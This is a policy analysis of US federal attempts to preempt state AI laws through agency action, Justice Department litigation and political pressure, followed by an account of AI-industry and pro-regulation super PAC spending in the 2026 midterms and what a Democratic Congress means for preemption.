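The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and no statute gives it general authority over AI models. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against the FCC's attempt to override state telephone regulation, writing that an agency "literally has no power to act" without a grant from Congress. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the commission could not bar states from making their own net neutrality rules after giving up its own authority to impose them. An FCC disclosure standard for AI models would face the same objection, and a court would probably rule on it before the standard displaced California's SB 53 or any other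 state law.

The FTC has a better starting point because its statute forbids deceptive business practices in nearly every industry. In July 2026 it voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement on AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the commission would pursue companies that distort an AI system's output toward undisclosed aims instead of what users request or reasonably expect. The FTC cited Colorado's AI Act as an example of a state law that appears to push companies into such distortion, and argued that federal law implicitly preempts the act wherever the two conflict.

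It is hard to find a case in which a state law would conflict with the FTC Act's ban on deception. Suppose a bank adjusts its lending model to reduce a racial gap in approvals because state law requires it. Under the FTC's theory, the bank might deceive customers who expect a neutral result. But the FTC is concerned with undisclosed aims, so the bank could obey both laws by telling its customers about the adjustment. It is also unclear which output is "truthful", because a credit score is a prediction and nobody knows yet whether the borrower will repay the loan.

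The example was also out of date, because Colorado had already replaced that law. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads its statute. Courts would give the FTC's reading some attention but would decide for themselves whether Congress meant to displace state law.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) argued that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that the government would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a comment jointly with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia.

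### The White House framework and voluntary model reviews

The order's request for legislation is the only part that could lead to broad preemption, because the president cannot broadly preempt state laws without Congress. It also contains the order's only list of protected subjects. The advisers were not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or the state's own use and purchase of AI. These exceptions do not apply to the litigation task force or the Commerce Department's list.

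The framework that followed in March 2026 called for Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to keep states from regulating how companies develop AI. It also called for federal laws on children, intellectual property and free speech, ABC News reported. It recommended that Congress rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new federal AI regulator. That recommendation was hard to reconcile with the bills Democrats were willing to support, which gave a federal body power over audits or releases.

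The White House then became more interested in overseeing the most capable models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit these models voluntarily for federal review. Developers can decline without breaking the law, so the order gives the government limited control. A voluntary review is also a weak basis for preempting state rules, because a company can take part and still file every report California requires.

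The export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model that same month had much more force. They carried penalties because Congress has given the president broad authority over exports. A president can therefore do a good deal to control AI companies with statutes written for other purposes, but none of those statutes provides a general way to cancel state AI laws.

### The Justice Department and xAI's lawsuits

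The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force in a memo to all Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's sole job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The president's order lets it challenge laws that the Commerce Department has not listed, and the Justice Department went to court over Colorado's AI Act without waiting for a list. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a slow process in which Commerce refers a law, the Justice Department sues and a court blocks the law, but only the referral is optional.

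The Justice Department has a separate task force for criminal and civil cases involving AI, such as those about its misuse. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported on the task force's creation in November.

#### Colorado

xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop Colorado's AI Act before its planned start on 30 June. The Justice Department moved to join the case later that month and filed its own complaint, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. This was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, as Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* noted. Colorado's was also the only state AI law that the order had named.

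The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how states can treat people differently by race or sex. It said the law would push companies to discriminate by requiring them to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. It also objected to the law's exemption for some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

The second argument is stronger, because the Supreme Court has become very skeptical of racial preferences, including those meant to promote diversity. The first would affect much more than AI, because federal employment law has long restricted hiring tests that disproportionately exclude one group without a good business reason. A court that accepted the argument in full would cast doubt on that restriction too.

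Colorado replaced the law in May, while enforcement was halted and about three weeks after the department stepped in, so no court had to decide the case. The lawsuit may have made legislators act sooner, but they had already postponed the law once, in 2025, under pressure from businesses and the governor.

By June the federal government had joined xAI's case against a state's AI law but had not started one of its own. The Associated Press reported that month that the White House had given no indication of going to court against such a law, which was true only if joining a case doesn't count.

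#### Minnesota

Minnesota's law, HF 1606, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or software from letting users create realistic nude images of identifiable people. It took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates images, sued in July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment.

xAI's best argument is against strict liability. According to its complaint, a company can owe the penalty even if it neither knew about nor intended the image. The Supreme Court held in 1959 that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without knowing what was in it, because booksellers would then refuse to stock lawful books too. An AI company might similarly block many lawful images to avoid the risk of producing an unlawful one. Minnesota can reply that its law covers a narrow category of obviously harmful images, and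 that xAI chose to build a tool that can make them.

On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a government brief in a case between other parties. The department took no position on whether the judge should block Minnesota's nudify ban, but it argued that the ban reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children, since Minnesota says it adopted the ban partly to combat child sexual abuse material.

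Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudified" images on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favored the state "without hesitation", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The hold is not a final ruling that the ban is unconstitutional.

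### Other First Amendment cases

Companies and individuals were challenging state AI laws before the order, and those cases give a better idea of which laws are vulnerable.

| State law | Challenger | Main claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655: platforms must block or label election deepfakes | Satirist Christopher Kohls, X Corp. and others | Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, preempts it | Struck down, August 2025 |
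| California AB 2839: ban on spreading deceptive election deepfakes | Kohls, X Corp. and others | Free speech | Struck down, August 2025 |
| New York law on algorithmic pricing: shops must disclose that they used a customer's data to set a price | National Retail Federation | Forced speech | Dismissed, October 2025 |
| California AB 2013: summaries of training data | xAI | Forced speech and loss of trade secrets | Judge refused to block it, March 2026 |
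| Colorado AI Act | xAI and the Justice Department | Free speech (xAI); equal protection (Justice Department) | Enforcement halted, April 2026; legislature replaced the law |
| Minnesota HF 1606: ban on "nudification" tools | xAI | Free speech | On hold since October 2026 |

State laws that restrict what people or their tools can create and share have fared worst in court, while laws that require companies to disclose facts about their own products have done better so far. Courts apply a lenient test when a state makes a business disclose uncontroversial facts about what it sells, and the New York judge used that test.

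SB 53 and the other frontier laws also rely on disclosure, but they are not certain to survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for X Corp. against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could argue that its view of catastrophic risk is just as controversial. California could answer that a developer's safety framework describes its own testing and security, which is closer to a statement about a product. The state has the better argument when it requires companies to disclose facts, such as who tested a model, but its argument is weaker when it requires a company's opinion of how dangerous its models might become.

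### The dormant Commerce Clause

Under a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause, states may not burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. Courts have long inferred this rule from Congress's power over that trade. The December order directed the task force to invoke it.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made it much harder to win a challenge to a state law based on its effects in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. California produces little pork, so nearly all the cost of changing the pens fell on farmers in other states. The pork producers conceded that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but argued that it was invalid because its practical effect was to control farming elsewhere.

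All nine justices agreed that such an effect alone does not invalidate a state law. Many ordinary state laws change what companies do in other states, and the Court saw the rule mainly as a ban on protecting local businesses from outside competition. The frontier laws look safe on this point. SB 53 applies to every large developer wherever it is based, and several of the largest are in California, so the law burdens the state's own industry.

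The producers also argued that the law's burden on interstate trade was clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost by only five votes to four, and the justices in the majority disagreed on why. Some thought judges could not sensibly weigh money against moral concerns about animals, while others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden. Six of the nine justices still accepted that courts can weigh burdens against benefits in some cases.

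An AI company could use that opening by arguing, as Frazier does, that a developer, unlike a pig farmer, cannot follow a state's training rule only for customers in that state. If a state required developers to change how they train models, a judge might well find the national burden heavy. This argument would be much harder to make against SB 53, because publishing a safety framework costs little compared with training a frontier model.

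In Colorado, the Justice Department's announcement relied on equal protection instead. A civil rights statute lets the attorney general join important equal protection cases, which may explain the choice. The department may also have doubted it could win under the Commerce Clause after the pork case.

### Pressure on Republican states

The task force can challenge only laws that states have passed. To stop a bill, the White House has to persuade state legislators, and it has had the most success with Republicans.

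In February 2026, the White House sent the leaders of Utah's Senate a short memo opposing HB 286, Representative Doug Fiefia's bill on the safety of frontier AI models. The bill, which a House committee had already approved, would also have required developers to publish plans for protecting children. The memo called the bill "unfixable" and suggested no changes that would make it acceptable.

The White House had no legal power to stop the bill, and the order's section on legislation treated child safety as a subject to leave to the states. But Republican leaders had little reason to spend part of a 45-day session on a bill that a Republican president opposed, and Fiefia withdrew it. He plans to bring it back in the 2027 session, so the White House may only have delayed it.

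In Louisiana, the administration's opposition came with a threat to money. Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) reported that legislators from both parties gave up bills after hearing that the state's broadband funds were at risk:

- Jay Luneau, a Democratic state senator, dropped a bill on how insurance companies use AI.
- Vincent Cox, a Republican representative, dropped one bill to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices and likenesses, and another to make employers disclose when they use AI for automation.

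Cox had heard about the administration's opposition from Governor Jeff Landry, also a Republican. "As much as I like my bills, our rural parishes need broadband," Cox said. This is the best evidence that the order changed what a state did, because the legislators cited the broadband money as their reason. At the time, the Commerce Department had not yet called any law onerous. The musicians' bill also resembled the federal protections against digital copies that the White House offered to support two months later.

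It is less clear whether White House pressure stopped a bill in Florida. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted an AI "bill of rights" with parental controls over chatbots, and argued that an executive order could not preempt state legislation. The state Senate passed a version in the regular 2026 session, but the House did not take it up. House Speaker Daniel Perez, like Trump, preferred to leave AI regulation to the federal government. But Perez and DeSantis had been feuding over other issues for more than a year, so the bill might have failed without any pressure from the White House.

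### Whether state legislation slowed

The order probably stopped a few bills in Republican-led states, but there is little evidence that it slowed state legislation much overall. Jones reports that CCIA expects states to stay active in 2027 and beyond. CCIA supports preemption, so it has a reason to emphasize growth in state bills, but the Future of Privacy Forum also found more bills in 2026 than in 2025.

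However, by Brennen's count, states enacted 12 fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and ten fewer states enacted any. Some of this drop is unrelated to Trump. Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten fewer states. The rest might reflect federal pressure, shorter election-year sessions or the wider retreat from broad AI bills, which began before the order.

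Republican-led states passed eight of the 14 companion-chatbot laws enacted by July 2026, which suggests that fear of the order was not widespread among Republicans. Most of those laws protect children, and the White House had said it would not target laws of that kind, so its pressure may have steered Republican legislators toward safer subjects. The pattern is uneven, since Iowa restricted health insurers' use of AI in the same year that Louisiana dropped its insurance bill.

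Democratic-led states mostly ignored the order. California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York were among the most active on AI guardrails, according to Jones. Illinois passed its audit law with almost unanimous support from both parties. The bill's sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state is "pretty independent". The governor signed the bill on 6 July, and NTIA still approved the state's broadband construction plan in August. Illinois could lose its leftover money if the Commerce Department publishes its list, but the state would then have a strong reason to sue.

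## How public opinion reaches lawmakers: lobbying, campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Most Americans want more AI regulation, but few seem to base their vote for Congress on it. A small number of companies and donors care enough to spend millions of dollars, and in 2026 they spent heavily on both sides. Neither side's spending achieved much in the closest races. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which rules out the easiest ways to enact a broad ban on state AI laws. Democrats still lack the votes to pass a strict federal law alone.

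### Why a popular rule may never become law

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $20 million each and be worth one dollar to each of 260 million American adults. Its benefits would total $260 million and its costs $100 million. But with $20 million at stake, each company will hire lobbyists and follow every amendment, while hardly anyone will write to a senator over a dollar. The economist Mancur Olson used this kind of reasoning in the 1960s to explain why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake.

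Elections only partly correct the imbalance. A voter who wants strict AI rules may still vote for a candidate who opposes them but agrees with the voter about taxes or abortion. Candidates therefore know they risk little by going against public opinion on a low-priority issue.

A federal bill also has to get through committees, both chambers, a possible filibuster and the president, and its opponents need to win at only one of those stages. This helps whoever prefers current law. These hurdles have prevented Congress from passing AI safety rules, but they have also protected state AI laws, because preemption needs an act of Congress too.

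Olson's argument fits AI imperfectly, because some of the money from concentrated interests supports regulation. Anthropic, one of the companies that frontier AI laws regulate, has paid for advocacy for stricter rules.

### How voters ranked AI

The best way to find out what matters to voters is to have them name the most important issue in their own words, since a list can remind them of issues they would not have thought of. The available 2026 figures are less direct, but they place AI low among voters' concerns.

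Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, measured how important 39 issues were to more than 6,000 people. AI had risen further than any other issue but ranked only 29th, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). AI would probably have ranked no higher if the question had been open-ended, because respondents would have had to think of it themselves.

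On election day, about four in ten voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly 30% for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI.

An issue that ranks low nationally can still dominate a local race. In Utah's June Republican primary, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee challenged Representative Blake Moore over Stratos, a huge proposed data center that had raised concerns about water. Moore did not oppose the project outright but wanted local communities to have a say. He won the primary, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

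### Lobbying on preemption

Companies that lobby Congress must report every quarter how much they spent and which issues and bills they lobbied on, but they do not have to divide the total among those issues. Meta or Amazon may lobby on taxes, privacy and competition in the same quarter as on AI, so their filings do not show how much they spent on preemption. The totals also generally leave out advertising and phone campaigns aimed at the public, such as those both sides ran during the 2025 fight over the moratorium.

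Election spending is easier to follow because most of it in this dispute came from super PACs, which must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

### The industry's super PACs

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025. Its backers include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. GZERO Media reported that it had raised $125 million to oppose candidates who favor regulation, and traced the strategy to the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake helped elect more than 50 candidates by rewarding allies in both parties and attacking critics.

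Gizmodo reported that Leading the Future has also supported Democrats, including Representatives Ritchie Torres of New York and Rob Menendez of New Jersey. That makes sense for a group that wants a federal law, since preemption has needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios that the group wants a national regulatory framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Both descriptions can be accurate. A national framework could leave state AI laws in place, but Leading the Future has chosen its opponents partly because they wrote such laws.

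In 2025 Meta started two super PACs of its own for state elections, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. It said it would spend tens of millions of dollars to support candidates who favor light AI regulation. If elected, these candidates could give Meta part of what it would gain from federal preemption by blocking AI bills in their own legislatures.

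### The groups that favor regulation

A rival network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, including a $20 million donation that Reuters reported in July 2026. When Anthropic first announced its support, it said the group would oppose preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

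Anthropic has stipulated that its donation must not be spent on elections. But a donation that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigns, so Anthropic may still have helped Public First's candidates indirectly.

By late June, groups favoring AI regulation had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million for Leading the Future and similar industry groups, according to a count of FEC filings that Rogelberg cites. More than half of the AI money in the 2026 primaries therefore supported candidates who favored regulation, which most voters tell pollsters they want.

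The filings may not clearly show who finally received Leading the Future's money. The super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis.

### The race against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight over AI took place in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier AI. When he ran for the House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up, Leading the Future made him its first target.

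The group spent $8.15 million against Bores. Groups that favor AI regulation, including Public First, spent $19.26 million to support him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Sledge's lower total of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks, so other groups probably account for the remaining $6 million. The race was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to advertising data in Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

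Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 39.1% to 35.0%. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* noted that this was one of Leading the Future's first wins in a competitive race. But Lasher also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

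The AI money's effect on the result is hard to judge. Lasher was the favorite, had Nadler's support and got $10 million in help from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

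Calvin's explanation is plausible, since the attacks brought Bores national attention. But it leaves out the $19 million that groups supporting him spent. His support might also have grown without any super PACs as voters learned more about the nine candidates. The two sides' spending could also have canceled out, in which case the result would be weak evidence of either side's effect.

Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians". Defeating Bores may therefore not have been Leading the Future's main purpose. The group wanted legislators to expect attacks if they regulated AI without the industry's agreement, while Public First wanted them to expect support for doing so.

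If that was the aim, the money could have worked by discouraging legislators from sponsoring bills, even without changing any votes. According to Gizmodo, Bores claimed in an op-ed that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. He was campaigning on the issue at the time and had a reason to contrast himself with the leadership.

Lasher's behavior and a result from Utah on the same day suggest that the warning had limited effect. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who had withdrawn his frontier safety bill under White House pressure, won a primary for the state Senate after criticizing AI super PACs in his campaign. He told Axios that he would keep working on AI policy there. But both men had already committed to regulation. Legislators who have not yet sponsored anything are the most likely to give in to a threat, and there is no public record of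 their decisions.

### AI money in the general election

AI groups became much more cautious after the primaries. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million on hand across its network, according to Bot Mutiny. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data center boom. Another, simpler reason may be that advertising can make more difference in primaries, where fewer people vote and they cannot rely on party labels to choose among the candidates.

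Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, and so did their largest general-election bet, in South Carolina. Public First, a rival of the industry groups, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Republicans lost nine Senate seats and more than 40 House seats that day, so many of these candidates would probably have lost without any connection to AI.

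Several reports combine AI money with the much larger sums that crypto companies spent. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November, spending $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

Most of the money spent on losing efforts came from the crypto industry, which accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million total. That leaves roughly $80 million for AI. In a later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reports that the crypto industry spent $64 million on its failed attempt to keep Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

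White also explains why a super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its power. Fairshake boasted of winning 86 of its 93 races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Kovacevich said AI groups also mostly support incumbents, so they would have a high win rate even if their money had no effect.

### Whether AI changed votes

After the election, some journalists credited anger about AI with part of the Democrats' success. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argued that opposition to data centers helped Democrats win. In a survey reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, big majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their community.

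Although the exit polls are good evidence that data centers were unpopular with voters, they are weak evidence that the issue decided how people voted. The big majority who disliked data centers probably includes many people who voted Republican, and an opinion that both parties' voters share cannot by itself explain why one party won. The economy and the state of democracy were much more common priorities, and either could have produced a large swing against the president's party.

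A better test would compare places with a disputed data center project to similar places without one. If Republicans lost more support in the first group, and had not already been losing support there, data centers would be a likely cause. The comparison would still need to account for differences between the candidates.

In a randomized experiment by the Institute for Family Studies, candidates gained support by backing AI liability. This is stronger evidence that AI as a campaign issue can influence votes. But voters in a real campaign would also hear about prices, wars and scandals, so the effect would probably be smaller.

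Opposition to data centers is also a poor guide to what voters think about preemption. People may object to a data center because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills without having a view on who should regulate chatbots. The White House had excluded state rules on data center infrastructure from those it wanted Congress to override.

Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election, according to Smith. The fall reflects what investors expected the new Congress to do, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did. Smith notes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign.

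### What the new Congress means for preemption

Democrats won both chambers, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which relied on race calls by the Associated Press. They will hold 56 Senate seats, counting two allied independents, and about 260 of the 435 House seats. The change in the Senate matters most for preemption because of the 60-vote threshold:

| | Until January 2027 | From January 2027 |
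|---|---|---|
| Democrats and allied independents | 47 | 56 |
| Republicans | 53 | 44 |
| Democrats that Republicans need to reach 60 votes | 7 | 16 |
| Republicans that Democrats need to reach 60 votes | 13 | 4 |
| Republicans that Democrats need to override a veto | 20 | 11 |

Before the election, LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* described Republicans' need for seven Democratic votes to pass a moratorium as an opportunity, because Republicans would have to offer some meaningful federal AI policy in return. From January, they would need 16 Democratic votes, and Democratic leaders would also have to agree to bring the bill to a vote.

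Republicans will also lose control of the two shortcuts they tried in 2025, budget reconciliation and the annual defense bill. Maria Cantwell is in line to replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

A ban on state laws with no federal rules in exchange therefore has almost no chance in the new Congress. A narrower trade is still possible, because Democrats will need Republican votes to pass a federal safety law and would need about 30 House Republicans to override a veto. Limited preemption of state frontier laws is an obvious offer, since Republican leaders asked for it in the September talks.

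In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Sarah Binder, who studies Congress at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that changing a bill enough to win four Republicans might bring in a dozen or more, because few senators are near the ideological center. For AI, that could mean either a broad majority for a compromise or no bill. Casey Burgat, a former Congressional Research Service specialist, expected investigations rather than laws, because he saw little room for bipartisan legislation.

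The Democrats may not agree among themselves either. Several of the new senators represent states that usually vote Republican, and Leading the Future has supported some House Democrats. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* described the party as struggling to find a coherent message on AI, with some members favoring light regulation even as the public became more uneasy. A majority elected mainly on other issues has no clear instructions from voters on how strict a federal AI law should be or which state laws it should replace.

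Democrats can pressure the administration without passing a law. Committee chairs could subpoena the Commerce Department's records on its missing list of "onerous" state laws and its threat to withhold broadband money. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees to agencies such as the FCC and the FTC.

Undoing the president's policy will be harder. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress vote to cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority in each chamber, but it does not apply directly to presidential actions such as the December 2025 order. If the FCC adopted a disclosure standard meant to displace state AI laws, Congress could vote to cancel it, but Trump could veto the resolution. The Justice Department can keep joining lawsuits against state AI laws whichever party controls Congress.
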